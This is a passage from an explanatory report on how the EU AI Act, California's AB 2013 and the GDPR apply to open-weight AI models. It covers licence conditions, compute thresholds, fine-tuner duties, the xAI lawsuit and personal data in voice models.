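To qualify, a licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The European Commission's guidelines list terms that disqualify a licence: limits to research or non-commercial use, bans on redistribution, extra conditions above a certain number of users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses. Llama 4 fails because of its 700-million-user clause, and Kimi K3 fails because large cloud companies need a separate agreement. Kimi K2's status is less clear, because its licence only requires large products to display the name Kimi K2, and the guidelines allow a licence to require attribution.

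Payment can disqualify a model even if its licence looks open. A developer loses the exemption by charging businesses while giving academics free access, or by offering the model only on its own paid or advertising-funded site. The developer can still sell optional support. The guidelines also treat a demand for personal data as payment, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. Meta's requirement that people give contact details before downloading Llama from Hugging Face might therefore be enough to disqualify it.

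The guidelines are more lenient about safety restrictions. A developer may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. The OSAID allows no such limits, because it grants the freedom to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission" (quoted in Foster, 2025, *Openness in AI and downstream governance*).

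It is unclear whether OpenRAIL-M would pass. Its ban on fully automated decisions that harm people's legal rights resembles the kind of restriction the Commission means to allow, but its ban on all medical advice seems too broad to be proportionate. Elsewhere in the same guidelines, the Commission writes that a licence should allow use without any restrictions except attribution and share-alike terms.

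| Question | AI Act exemption | OSAID |
|---|---|---|
| Must the weights be public? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the training code be public? | No | Yes |
| Must the training data be public? | No, only a summary | No, but a complete description and lists of sources |
| Must the developer explain how to use the model? | Yes, including its limitations | No |
| May the licence restrict uses? | Yes, for proportionate safety reasons | No |
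| May the developer charge for the model? | No | No rule against charging for copies |
| Do very capable models lose the status? | Yes, if they pose systemic risk | No |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b does not meet the Open Source AI Definition, but its public weights, published architecture and Apache 2.0 licence appear to satisfy the AI Act's conditions for open-source models, provided it does not pose systemic risk. A company may be unable to retrain a model even if it is described as "open source" under the AI Act.

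### Counting computation

The European Commission usually considers a model general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

For a typical language model, the guidelines estimate training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, P counts only those. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The table applies the formula to some of the models discussed earlier.

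| Model | P | D | Training compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-2T | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Below the general-purpose threshold |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.9 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| A model of Kimi K3's size | 104 billion | 16 trillion (assumed) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | At the systemic-risk threshold |

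Comma's developers probably have no duties as providers of a general-purpose model, even though Comma is the most openly licensed model in the table. A developer that trains a model as large as K3 is likely to lose the exemption regardless of the model's licence, because training on 16 trillion tokens is not unusual.

The thresholds are only indicative. A model that only turns text into speech falls outside these rules even if its training used 10²⁴ FLOP, because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The rules therefore exclude Kokoro-82M, the single-voice models trained on LJSpeech, and models that only transcribe speech.

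### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The European Commission treats a fine-tuner as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is fine-tuning that uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

Olmo 3 32B took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning all the weights takes the same compute per token as the original training, so a fine-tuner would need to train on nearly two trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Training on a billion tokens of medical text uses 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one six-thousandth of the original compute.

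The guidelines also let people estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Olmo 3 32B took 1.4 million chip-hours. The Commission assumes that H100 chips have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and run at 50% utilisation, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the estimate from the formula above. The chip-hours cover every stage of training, while that formula counts only the main one, and the chips may have run at less than half their peak speed. Since the Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%, a fine-tuner near the threshold would have to investigate the difference.

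If the fine-tuner does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. The second threshold can be so low that a fine-tuner takes on duties only because the developer did not disclose its training compute. A fine-tuner of a 32-billion-weight model whose developer disclosed nothing about its training would pass it after about 174 billion tokens, compared with almost two trillion for Olmo.

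A fine-tuner who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and public summary have to cover only the data the fine-tuner added. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the new one is presumed to have it too, and the fine-tuner must notify the Commission and take on the risk-assessment duties. Later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's life, so on that reading K3.1 Pro is still the same model as K3.

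The European Commission's *General FAQ* says fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances. That spares small developers much paperwork, but the guidelines' one-third threshold is based on compute, which is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The guidelines' underlying test, a significant change in systemic risk, might still cover such a case, but a fine-tuner relying on the one-third threshold would not expect it to.

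### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act from 27 July, did not change the duties of general-purpose model providers or the open-source exemption. Most of its amendments concern AI systems, the finished products that people build around models.

When a company puts an open model into a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, the company and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access it needs to comply. The amended text lists AI models among the things a supplier may provide, and the exception for open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. It is unclear how this would work for a model that thousands of people download without contacting its developer. These rules apply to most stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027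 and to those that are part of regulated products from August 2028.

Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must also mark the output in a machine-readable way. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The duty covers a company that sells a reading app built on Kokoro-82M, even though the model is not general-purpose. An open-source licence gives no exemption.

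Since 2 December the Act has also banned systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if that is the system's purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The way the provider released the system partly determines which corrections are reasonable after misuse, and the regulation gives open-source release as an example.

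The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate a model and order its withdrawal from the market. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission may ask for access to weights, source code and the infrastructure that runs the model, and may order interim measures in urgent cases. A provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and the Commission must hear them before it closes a case they started.

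Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extension covers DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, but not gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. Providers of the older models do not have to retrain them, and may leave out information about the training data that no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, if they say so and explain why.

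### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data since 1 January 2026. It covers systems released since 2022 that are available to Californians, whether free or paid, and has no open-source exemption. Anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use counts as a developer. A modification is substantial if it materially changes how the system works or performs, including through fine-tuning. The law has no compute threshold, so it can apply to someone who trains Olmo on a billion tokens of medical text, even though that person has no provider duties in Europe.

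The documentation must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, size and copyright status, whether they contain personal information, when the developer collected the data, and whether synthetic data was used. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an illustrator may learn of a dataset and a collection period to investigate, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

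xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, reports that a federal court refused in March 2026 to suspend it, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. OpenAI and Anthropic have published disclosures. xAI's appeal reached a hearing at the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, according to Popular AI, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

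Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*, reports that xAI compares its datasets to the formula for Coca-Cola, while supporters of the law, AB 2013, compare the disclosure to an ingredient label. The label is the better comparison for the names of sources. It fits dataset sizes less well, because a drinks label does not give the amount of each flavouring, but AB 2013 lets developers give sizes in general ranges. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) says the public needs such information because technology companies control nearly all information about their systems.

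### Describing data that nobody disclosed

A fine-tuner who trains the one-weight model on a new measurement, (4, 8.4), changing the weight from 2.036 to 2.046, can describe that measurement but not the three that produced the original weight. The EU avoids this problem by limiting the fine-tuner's training-data summary to the new data.

AB 2013 is less clear about whether fine-tuners must describe the data behind their base model. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the law's central duty, which concerns "the data used by the developer to train" the system. That suggests fine-tuners need to describe only their own data. But the law also requires a summary of the datasets used in the system's "development", which could include the base model's data because the fine-tuned system could not exist without it. The narrower reading seems better, because the broader one would require people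 to publish facts they have no way to learn.

A fine-tuner can do more than the minimum by describing their own data fully, naming the exact version of the base model, linking to any California disclosure or EU summary its developer has published, and stating which topics remain unknown. They should not guess at these from the model's behaviour. If the model reproduces a novel, that does not show which dataset contained the novel, when the developer collected it or whether anyone paid for it. With Olmo 3, a fine-tuner can link to the training data itself.

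### Personal data in someone else's model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies separately from the AI Act, and Regulation 2026/1744 leaves it in force. The GDPR requires a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest", for almost any use of information about an identifiable person. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data, only relations between fragments of text. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was stricter. Under its Opinion 28/2024, issued that December, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or through ordinary prompts, is insignificant.

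The Board also considered cases where one company unlawfully trains a model on personal data and another deploys it. If the model is anonymous, the developer's breach does not make the deployment unlawful, although the deployer still needs a legal basis for any personal data in its users' prompts. If personal data remains in the model, the deployer should make an appropriate assessment before using it, such as by checking where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law. Riskier uses call for a more thorough assessment.

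As with copyright, how much a deployer can check depends on how open the model is. A hospital can search Olmo 3's training text for patients' names, but can only run extraction tests on gpt-oss-120b. Finding the source of personal data does not make its use lawful. For example, a blog post under CC BY may describe the author's neighbour, who never agreed to the use of their data. An authority can order a company to stop using a model or, in serious cases, to delete it. A deployer with a properly documented assessment is in a much better position to argue for a milder remedy.

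The law has changed slightly since the opinion. In a September 2025 case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data can be personal for one holder but not for another who has no reasonable way to identify the people in it. That may help a deployer who holds only weights. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed stating in the GDPR that legitimate interests can justify developing and operating AI. Regulation 2026/1744 did not make that change, but it lets deployers process sensitive data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias.

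### Recorded voices

One example the Board's opinion gives of a model that cannot be anonymous is a generative model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to imitate them. A text-to-speech model trained only on LJSpeech fits that description closely, because its one voice belongs to a named person, Linda Johnson. A company in Berlin that uses the model would need a legal basis under the GDPR even if Johnson lives in the United States, because either the company's location or the speaker's can make the law apply.

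The fact that the recordings are in the public domain does not provide that basis. The company could claim a legitimate interest, but it would have to show that it needs this particular voice and that its interest outweighs hers, given what she could reasonably expect. LibriVox's policy on reusing recordings is weak evidence that she expected a synthetic copy of her voice, so an advertiser would have a much harder time showing this than a research group comparing two vocoders.

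Consent is clearer, but under the GDPR a speaker can withdraw it at any time. A company that runs the model on its own servers can then remove the voice, but a developer who has released the weights can only take down its own copy and ask others to do the same. Developers who plan to release weights should explain this to speakers before they record.

Models trained on thousands of voices are harder to classify. Many store a separate set of numbers for each speaker, so anyone with the weights can generate speech in a particular speaker's voice. If the speaker is an anonymous Common Voice volunteer, the company may have no reasonable way to identify them, and after the 2025 ruling it could argue that the numbers are not personal data in its hands. The argument weakens once the company publishes the generated speech, because the volunteer's friends may recognise the voice. A developer can reduce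 the risk by deleting the numbers for individual speakers, offering only blended voices, and checking that none closely resembles a real speaker.
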